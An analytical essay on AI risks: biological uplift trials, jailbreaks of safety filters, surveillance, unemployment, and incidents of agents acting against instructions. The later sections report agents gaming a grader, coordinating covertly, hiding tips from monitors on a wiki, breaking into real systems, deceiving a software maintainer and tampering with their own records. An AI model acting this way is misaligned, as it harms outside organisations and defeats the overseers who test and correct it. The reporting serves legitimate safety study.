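Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, at which 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, though chance could explain the difference. People with models also tended to get further before they failed. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

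Nine successes are too few to show much. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models didn't transform what beginners could do, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter.

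Most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had made predictions were nevertheless surprised. On average, they had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to succeed. METR (2026) reports that several people then somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

A common explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation because a video can show people what to do with their hands.

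Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another reason in the participants' chat logs and notebooks. One task required people to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. By the original count, 56 people with models had chosen correctly and 12 of those went on to succeed, so the hands-on assembly seemed to be the hard part. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used pieces and a method that could have worked. The success rate for assembly may therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

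The models in the 2025 trial often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's reassuring result is already out of date. Only a new trial could show whether better advice leads to more finished work.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a beginner needs weeks to learn basic manual techniques without supervision, and years to learn how to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills. As evidence that these skills are attainable, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022.

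That number is a problem for their argument. If basic skills were nearly enough, a very large number of people could already carry out an attack, and a model would increase their number by a smaller proportion. Attacks would then be absent mainly because people rarely want to commit one. Alternatively, most graduates may lack something else, such as judgement about what will work, which a model might supply.

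In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) also argue that people rely too much on the need for tacit knowledge to prevent misuse. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes follow difficult written instructions, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

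### What experts can do with a model

A model might help experts as well as beginners. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, describes how specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. No expert in Anthropic's tests has yet given any model a 4, the score for help at the level of a world-leading specialist.

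In a separate exercise, biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled at using models. They had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting crops from an engineered disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But there was no comparison group working without the model, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

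The expert tests also show why ability is still not fully separated from intention. For now, a model helps people most if they already have some ability. Mythos 5.1 produced optimistic plans, including some figures that turned out to be guesses, and corrected them when somebody objected. People who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a known weapon. It acts on the assumption that the model can. Anthropic is judging its own product, and outsiders have no comparable trial to check its judgements against.

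### From a trial to an attack

Active Site's trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. The participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and nobody was trying to catch them. They did the tasks separately, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. Completing every task would not have shown that anyone could set up a laboratory or make a weapon, let alone release one.

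An attacker might do better than the participants in other respects. Participants could not study outside their sessions, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. An attacker could spend a year on the work and might begin with some training. The trial also measured how the average beginner does, whereas a catastrophe might require only one unusually capable person. Five people completed the core tasks using only the internet, so some non-specialists could do them even without a model's help.

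The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a more alarming result, a fivefold uplift. They evidently don't expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory skill, which makes sense if many other obstacles remain. But a doubling would still be serious, and these forecasts deserve some caution given the poor predictions about the first trial.

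### Why refusals fail

Carlini argues that training models to refuse dangerous requests would not be enough even if nobody could jailbreak them. Somebody who wants to attack a program can claim to own it and ask for help finding a flaw in order to fix it. The model usually can't check this claim because it has only the conversation to go on.

Biology has the same difficulty. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* points out that developing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to stop. If a model refused every request that might be useful to an attacker, it would be no help to vaccine researchers, but accepting every stated purpose would let anyone get help by lying.

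The record of defences against deliberate attack is also poor. In 2018 Carlini and two co-authors examined nine newly published defences for image classifiers, and got round six completely and a seventh partly. Two years later he and other colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tried. Each defence's inventors had tried to design attacks suited to it, but Carlini's team designed better ones. Real attackers can design better attacks too, so a defence that passes its inventors' tests may not last long.

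In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse from language models, despite the models' safeguards. However, the models were from 2025, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which had stricter safeguards.

### Filters and universal jailbreaks

Developers no longer rely on refusals alone. They also run classifiers, separate and smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content. These classifiers have an easier job than the defences Carlini broke, because they have to recognise a few forbidden subjects rather than label every possible picture correctly. Developers can also watch for repeated attempts and close the account, whereas a researcher attacking an image classifier can usually try as often as they like.

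Early tests of the filters were encouraging. In Anthropic's first large test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. But when the company invited the public to attack an improved version in February 2025, somebody found one within about a week.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the work was getting harder. For one type of biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Seven hours of work would not stop a government, but it might discourage a lone amateur, particularly if the company notices the attempts.

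As of December 2026 the dispute over universal jailbreaks remains open. Anthropic said in June that nobody had found one for Mythos, but that doesn't prove that none exists. In September the company said that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the version of the model with stronger safeguards, but that statement was about cybersecurity. For biology, Anthropic combines filters with payments to people who report weaknesses, a rapid response to new jailbreaks and protection against theft of the model. It considers the remaining risk of catastrophe "low, but still not negligible", which fits the evidence better than a claim that the filters can't fail.

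Filters also inconvenience honest people. Suppose a million people ask about biology and ten of them mean harm. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else will stop about 10,000 harmless people, more than a thousand for each dangerous one it catches. Anthropic responds by passing the suspicious question to a less capable model, which is much milder than closing the user's account.

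The first version of Fable 5 diverted almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut these diversions by about 85%, though the company kept its restrictions on virology and toxicology. Fewer false alarms make a filter less disruptive for users, but the 85% figure doesn't show whether the filter still catches as many dangerous requests.

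A company can also try to find out who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable for most purposes, but it has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

Checking someone's identity reveals their qualifications, but not necessarily their intentions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. They show that monitoring can catch suspicious work by trained people, but they don't establish that any of the scientists wanted a weapon, and nobody can say how many similar cases the company missed.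 Gounder also points out that no law required Anthropic to act.

None of these measures works on a model that people can download and run on their own computers, where the developer can't watch the conversation or close an account. The developer can't recall the model either, so it would need to know about any dangerous uplift before release. METR suggests running large laboratory trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if the results are bad, but acknowledges that this plan depends on being able to reverse a release. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way.

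## Slow harms: surveillance, lost work and concentrated power

An engineered disease would be a single event with a date and probably a culprit, but some of the harms that worry Carlini would build up slowly and have neither. For example, a government could read a little more of its citizens' mail each year, and companies could leave one vacancy after another unfilled.

Carlini traces most of these harms to one cause, which is that large abuses no longer require many people. Those people had to be paid, and some refused to take part or talked to the press. A model costs only its computing, which makes tailored fraud profitable, and Carlini expects it neither to refuse nor to leak. Carlini also argues that the consciences of ordinary staff were a safeguard, although nobody designed them as one.

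Each additional person working on a secret surveillance programme makes exposure more likely. If each of 1,000 staff independently had a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year, the programme would have about a 0.7% chance of staying secret for the year, compared with about 95% for a staff of ten. The 0.7% figure is too low for real agencies, which screen their employees and have kept large programmes secret for years. Even a staff of ten could include someone who exposes the programme. Edward Snowden, who exposed American mass surveillance in 2013, had worked as a systems administrator, and an automated programme would still need a few administrators.

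### From one suspect to a whole country

In 1900, a government that wanted to monitor a dissident had to send a team to follow him on foot and stand close enough to overhear him. By the 1950s, in Carlini's account, one person could listen to many telephone lines, and Congress and the courts responded with legal limits on wiretaps. By the 2000s, someone at a desk could track almost anyone. Software later made it possible to follow a person across thousands of cameras and turn phone calls into searchable text, but people still had to make sense of the material.

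Language models can do much of that work. The model that inferred an affair from an Enron employee's emails did roughly what a secret policeman does with a dissident's letters. Some invented figures illustrate the possible saving. If an officer costs $50,000 a year and can keep up with the messages of 50 people, a country of 100 million needs two million officers, at $100 billion a year. A model that read each person's messages for a cent a day would cost $365 million a year. A 2020 article from CNAS, a Washington think tank, had already pointed out that nobody has to pay a program to read text messages.

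Total surveillance would let a government punish even minor offences. Most people have driven too fast or failed to stop completely at a stop sign, and they escape punishment because police officers have more important work. In July 2026 Schneier and Jon Penney described a future system that would enforce every rule the way a speed camera enforces the speed limit, fining people immediately and adding each offence to their government record.

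Democracies are building some parts of a surveillance system. In March 2025, Carlini cited the US government's plan to use AI to look for "pro-Hamas" students to deport. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, mentions more recent scrutiny of tools that would help the immigration agency ICE identify people to deport. Carlini expects officials to defend such searches by saying that no human has looked at anybody's data. That might be true, but it would also mean that no human who might have objected was involved in the search.

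### Why dissidents are hard to find

The best argument against the all-seeing state is arithmetical. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, consider a system that is 99% accurate and searches for the one citizen in 10,000 who threatens the regime. A million people would include 100 such citizens, and the system would catch 99 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900. The share of flagged people who are real threats would be

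99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Police who use software to find an autocrat's opponents can pursue 10,000 innocent people and make enemies of them, or set a stricter threshold and miss some real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They add that citizens change their habits once they know what the software looks for, and that local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

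They go too far in saying that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. They assume people have to check the alarms, which is slow. If a model could check each flagged person a second time, with the same accuracy and independently of the first check, about 98 real threats and 100 innocent people would remain. In practice the second check would not be independent, because it would draw on the same misleading records. Still, automated checking makes the dilemma less severe. Carlini also doubts people in power would care much about false alarms.

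China's rulers did have to care about public anger in 2022. The country's pandemic app gave everyone a green, yellow or red code that determined where they could go. Officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. In November, anger at such controls and at lockdowns brought crowds onto the streets of several cities. The government soon dropped most restrictions, but it also detained or pressured some protesters. The Henan officials already knew whom they wanted to stop, so they didn't need an accurate prediction. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI is much better at following known people than at discovering unknown ones.

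Iran installed cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but women kept breaking it. Millions of people joined protests in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. Lian argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that detecting violations is not enough to enforce a rule, and that the people who enforce it can still disobey. Enough of them obeyed in Iran to keep the regime in power, so the human limit that Carlini fears losing was already weak there.

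None of these systems depended on a capable language model, so their failures are better evidence about politics than about what the newest technology can do.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Every ruler stays in office through the support of a group that political scientists call the winning coalition. Carlini says that in an autocracy it is often 10% to 20% of the population, and he worries that AI could reduce it to "some trivial slice". He admits that this is well outside his field.

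"The AI Autocrat", which Seva Gunitsky and Schneier published in *Foreign Affairs* on 1 October 2026, starts from an old problem for dictators. They need generals, censors and police chiefs, but a capable general is also the person best placed to stage a coup. Dictators therefore tend to appoint loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises two ways AI might solve this problem for them.

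Governments can use AI to watch subordinates more closely. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Governments can also use AI to replace subordinates who might disobey. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at a Russian state channel, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the war in Ukraine. Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian network RT, has since said that some of its anchors are artificial. She was pleased that they "don't need a salary or insurance" and won't get arrested.

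Gunitsky also cites a Russian minister who said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and an announcement that AI agents would take over half of the United Arab Emirates federal government's operations within two years. These are promises, and governments often miss their targets for new computer systems. Officials may also resist AI systems. Local governments found Zero Trust intolerable, and from 2019 the officials it monitored got it rolled back.

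Gunitsky and Schneier's own main objection is that the systems need engineers. The ruler can't judge the engineers' work, and the engineers can delay an alert or decide which threats the ruler hears about. They call these engineers digital praetorians, after the guards who came to choose Rome's emperors. When computer specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, the government offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from military service. Most autocracies would also have to rent their best models from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Emirates' giant data centre, so the US government could interfere with it.

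This is a real problem for dictators, but little comfort to the people they rule. A few hundred well-paid engineers are much easier to keep happy than a tenth of the population, and if they betray the ruler, they may simply hand the machinery to a rival. The dependence could also be temporary. Gunitsky met a prominent AI researcher who was convinced such systems would soon be fully autonomous, but Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that even artificial general intelligence doesn't promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy".

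The same tools threaten the ability of civil servants in democracies to resist abuses of power. In March 1920, a coup in Berlin collapsed within days after a general strike, partly because many civil servants refused to carry out the plotters' orders. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that officials can resist abuses partly because politicians can't see everything they do. AI tools can now combine records that used to sit in separate systems, so a leader could identify and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. Nagawa wants stronger legal protection for officials.

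### Would a model refuse?

Carlini's claim that a model will never refuse is too strong for current products. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a model that won't help with a poison could also refuse to draw up a list of dissidents. But these refusals would be easy to get around, as they are in biology, because harmful requests can look the same as legitimate ones. For example, the secret police could ask for a summary of somebody's messages in the same words as a detective with a warrant.

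If a minister gives a thousand officials an abusive order, some will obey and others won't, but a thousand copies of one model will mostly respond alike. If the developer has trained the model to recognise such orders, every copy may refuse, which would be a stronger limit than most civil services provide. But a government that has trained the refusals out of its own copy of the model may have no staff left who would refuse.

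The important question is therefore who controls the model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that an institution's leaders could have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them, or one with secret loyalties. It proposes setting rules for the legitimate use of AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and ensuring that others have enough power to prevent a coup. A mild case of misplaced loyalty already occurred in 2025, when, as Carlini recalls, Elon Musk's model Grok answered questions about Israel and the Palestinians by searching for Musk's opinion. Its developers called this unintended and said they had fixed it.

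A government that rents access to a model also risks exposure, because the developer may be watching how the model is used. Anthropic uncovered the Chinese state-backed spying campaign of 2025 because the spies were using Claude. If a government downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer can't see that use.

### Unemployment so far

Like his argument about fraud, Carlini's argument about jobs doesn't depend on models being brilliant. Banks already make callers go through layers of recorded menus because it saves money. If a model could deal with 70% of the questions, a bank might replace most of its call centre even though customers preferred the staff. A company that has trained one model for a job can also run a million copies, whereas it has to train each new employee separately.

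In March 2025, Carlini forecast at least a 10% chance that US unemployment would rise above 10% within five years if nobody intervened. Since the official monthly figures began in 1948, unemployment has been above 10% in two periods, 1982–83 and the spring and summer of 2020, and AI caused neither. A five-year window chosen at random since 1948 has about a 15% chance of including part of one of those periods, so the forecast is less dramatic than it sounds. It is bolder if Carlini meant unemployment caused by AI, which the context suggests, but a recession could also make it come true.

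Twenty months into the five years, unemployment was 4.0%. The rate fell that month because people left the labour market (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Only people looking for work count as unemployed, and the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. But that decline is too small to hide a catastrophe. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, the rate would have been about 4.6% even if all of the missing million had been looking for work without success. Reaching 10% would take some ten million more unemployed people.

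Employers also cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, thought this was no cause for alarm because nearly everyone who wanted a job already had one.

A low overall rate can hide losses in particular occupations. In February, Bengio and colleagues found some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in fields such as writing. Layoff figures would leave out much of this decline, because companies can leave vacancies unfilled without dismissing anyone.

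AI is also creating some work. According to Rainey, investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, though a young writer who can't find a first job may not live near a factory or want to work in one.

The record is evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by the end of 2026, but it barely tests Carlini's forecast, which allowed up to a 90% chance that mass unemployment would not happen by 2030.

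### The next job

The usual objection is that machines have been taking over people's work for more than two centuries, and people have found other work. Carlini mentions an 1863 letter to a newspaper that called for the destruction of every machine, and grants that machines made life much better. He replies that this describes how things turned out after society had adapted. Many of the people who lost their jobs never did well again.

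The speed of the change matters a great deal here, as a rough formula shows:

extra unemployment ≈ share of workers displaced each year × years each takes to find new work

If machines displace 1% of workers a year and each displaced worker needs six months to find another job, unemployment rises by half a percentage point. If they displace 5% a year and each worker needs two years, it rises by ten points. Everyone finds a new job in both cases, so the historical objection could be right about the long run even if the country went through something like a depression first.

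Carlini also suspects that the long run may be different this time. Economists have a good answer to part of this worry. Even if machines were better than people at everything, their number would be limited, so it would make sense to use them where their advantage was greatest and leave the rest of the work to people. But although this means people would still have work, it doesn't guarantee them a decent wage. If a machine can make coffee for a fifth of what a barista charges, the barista has to find customers who will pay five times as much to have a person make it, or accept much less money. Carlini thinks few jobs could survive on such customers.

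Replacing workers with machines would shift income to the machines' owners. Today, for example, a company such as Uber pays part of each taxi fare to a driver, but if the car drives itself, its owner keeps that part. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that replacing workers would concentrate wealth and weaken the people who might resist an authoritarian government. Workers also can't go on strike if their employer no longer needs them.

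It is hard to find a remedy for this problem that doesn't move the power somewhere equally worrying. In August 2026 Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed that the United States nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. This would take the models away from private shareholders but give them to the government, the institution with the most use for mass surveillance.

### A few dollars each

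The remaining harm comes from models that do their work badly. Carlini observes that employees usually say so when a task is too difficult, and then they learn. A model may simply produce an answer. Companies may use the model anyway because it is cheap, or because a manager believes the advertising. Models already screen tenants and job applicants, who often can't find out why they were rejected.

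Carlini doesn't expect any one of these errors to cost billions. He worries about a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people, which comes to a few dollars each. The total is

harm = number of decisions × error rate × average cost of an error

Cheap models increase the number of decisions made, so total harm can rise even if the error rate falls. But the models have to be compared with whoever would otherwise have decided. Landlords and hiring managers make mistakes and have prejudices, and replacing them with a more accurate model would reduce the harm from the same decisions.

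An average can hide what happens to particular people, though. Suppose ten landlords each wrongly reject 10% of good tenants, independently of one another. Almost no good tenant is rejected by all ten. If the landlords instead all use one model that makes half as many mistakes, all ten reject the same 5% of good tenants, who may then have nowhere to live.

Shared weaknesses also attract attackers. Carlini imagines someone who finds a string of characters that makes a bank's model approve any loan, and then uses it on thousands of fraudulent applications. A bank with a hundred loan officers would be as vulnerable only if all of them were easily fooled.

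Small errors are hard to correct because almost no one will sue over three dollars. Making the company responsible for what its model produces would help, because a regulator or a group of customers could then combine many small losses into one case. According to Schneier and Sanders, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026, although Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves.

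## When models act against instructions

A misaligned model keeps arriving at the same unintended result, whereas ordinary errors have no consistent direction. A model that screens tenants may wrongly reject one person and wrongly accept the next, and nobody could infer a goal from those errors. Carlini's comparison of misaligned models with the chess program Stockfish is apt, because we can predict that Stockfish will beat us without being able to predict any of its moves. Carlini puts "wants" in quotation marks because a language model is only mathematics and statistics, but he finds the word useful for describing such behaviour.

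If someone blocks Stockfish's best line of attack, it searches for another. Investigators can test a language model in a similar way, by changing its circumstances and checking whether its behavior still leads to the same outcome.

| Explanation | Example | What to expect if the circumstances change |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An agent deletes a database while trying to fix a fault | A different mistake, or none |
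| Misuse | A thief has a model write an exploit | The attacks stop when the thief stops asking |
| Badly set-up test | A model attacks a real company because its instructions called everything a simulation | It stops once it has good evidence that the company is real |
| Misalignment | A model breaks into a system that is off limits in order to pass a test | It looks for another way to pass, allowed or not |

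One incident can have more than one explanation. A company may set up a test badly and also discover that its model carries on when it should stop.

Misalignment can also be trivial. A program playing a boat-racing game learned to go in circles collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. This is called reward hacking, or earning the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. Carlini points out that people who worry about misalignment have the death of all humans in mind, not failures like this one. The incidents of 2026 were more serious than this example, but nobody died in them.

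### The Hugging Face break-in

Starting on 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Each agent had to attack a practice program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the attack worked. The instructions allowed agents to use only one particular vulnerability for each task. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another or with the internet.

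Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July, one left a request for help where other agents could see it, and they began to answer.

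Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, found that about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of these agents joined in breaking into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

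The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. They had no need to steal the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a grader would check their records and fail them for getting the flag improperly. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, and 97 showed an interest in the grader.

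OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and received full marks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another stopped the group from emailing a stranger to ask for access, on the grounds that this would be manipulative. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which went on to do so.

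Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. One asked a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". OpenAI trains its models to divide work and share results with other agents, and it thinks they carried this habit into a test where each agent should have worked alone.

The same thing had already happened during training. In May agents began leaving notes for one another in places they weren't supposed to use, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. Cheating increased too. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original got hold of the original and copied it. The training system gave it a high reward, which made such behaviour more likely. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related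 security problem in early July didn't realise what the messages meant.

The independent inquiry had serious limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could investigate and excluded the training runs and a later break-in at its own research computers. They had over a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They didn't catch it lying to them but couldn't rule it out. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, who objects that groups like METR depend on a company's goodwill for their access. These problems make the findings about motive less certain but hardly affect the main facts, since OpenAI and Hugging Face have both acknowledged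 the break-in.

### A German wiki and four Claude incidents

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki as another message board for about two months. DseWiki was a largely dormant German website for programmers that anyone could edit. Nolan reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits, swapping tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 names among the posts, though one agent could have used several. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent left a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

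The public learned of this only because independent researchers found the posts in late August. After Reuters reported the incident, OpenAI confirmed it and described it as misalignment. A spokesperson said that the incident was unrelated to Hugging Face and that the company had disclosed relevant incidents. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) appeared within days. The known cases are therefore only those that companies looked for and published, or that outsiders happened to find. If the number of known cases rises next year, it may be because more people are looking.

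OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each model's exercise was to find a flag by attacking a fictional target. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

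- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a made-up company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four separate runs it attacked the real company. It recognised that the company was real but carried on, in some runs because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of code, where it stayed for about an hour and 15 real systems installed it. Early on, the model had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026.
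- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abort its task and couldn't. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

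### Better isolation or better judgement?

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tests. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits also considers the year's incidents mainly security failures. There is a good argument for this view. Anthropic had told its models to attack whatever held the flag and assured them none of it was real. If the company had isolated the test properly, the same models would have harmed nobody, as Anthropic still believes.

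The argument would be stronger if models reliably stopped once they had good evidence that a target was real and off limits. The internal research model seemed to do this when it backed off. Anthropic checked this by restarting the models from various points in their original runs, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw, and in September it withdrew its first account.

When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the run without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. The internal research model may have retreated by chance, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 responded better, and was much less likely to proceed when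 researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic now blames two faults in the models' own judgement. These are "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm. The company also admits that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

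Biased reasoning can also mislead whoever is checking the model. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would not have flagged the Mythos 5 run, because it relied on the model's reasoning, which contained repeated claims that nothing around the model was real.

A company has an interest in blaming a faulty test rather than its product, so Anthropic's change of mind carries some weight. But Anthropic also supports slowing down AI development across the industry and cites the incidents as a reason for it, so the change of mind isn't entirely against its interests.

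The best evidence that the models' judgement matters comes from testing several models in the same situation. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Since the environment was the same, the difference must come from the models. But in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that nothing was real. Nobody can be sure what they would do if they believed the situation was real.

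Isolation is even less of an explanation for an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, which deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet during a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the institute's account, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), the agent invented several identities and used them to persuade a maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. When somebody challenged this in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute could have kept the model offline, but many agents are useful only because they can go online.

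Better isolation would have prevented most of the damage in these cases, but it would not have changed what the models were inclined to do. Developers should improve isolation and also examine those inclinations.

OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Customers are therefore probably in much less danger than the tests alone would suggest. But the behaviour could return wherever someone leaves out those protections, as OpenAI's own researchers did.

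### Signs of losing control

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, said that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in helped prompt him to speak out when he resigned in September, though he stressed that the problem was broader. Hall writes that Coxon and Evan Hubinger see the break-ins as early signs of a possible catastrophe. On this view, the limited damage matters little, because a habit of ignoring restrictions and gathering access may be manageable in today's models but disastrous in much more capable ones.

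Their interpretation would have more support if agents pursued aims unrelated to any assigned task, hid from people rather than from automated graders, or resisted attempts to stop them. It would be especially worrying if the same aims turned up in very different settings.

METR's inquiry classified the reasoning of 100 agents. Of these, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 in helping other agents. One agent wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task. The agents on the German wiki also tried to continue after its moderators intervened. The newsletter Import AI (2026) argues that improvised communication could make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals of their own.

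But most of what the agents did at Hugging Face can be traced to trying to pass a test. At least a fifth of the agents in the inquiry's records showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to deceive the automated grader and showed only rare, weak signs of trying to hide from people. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

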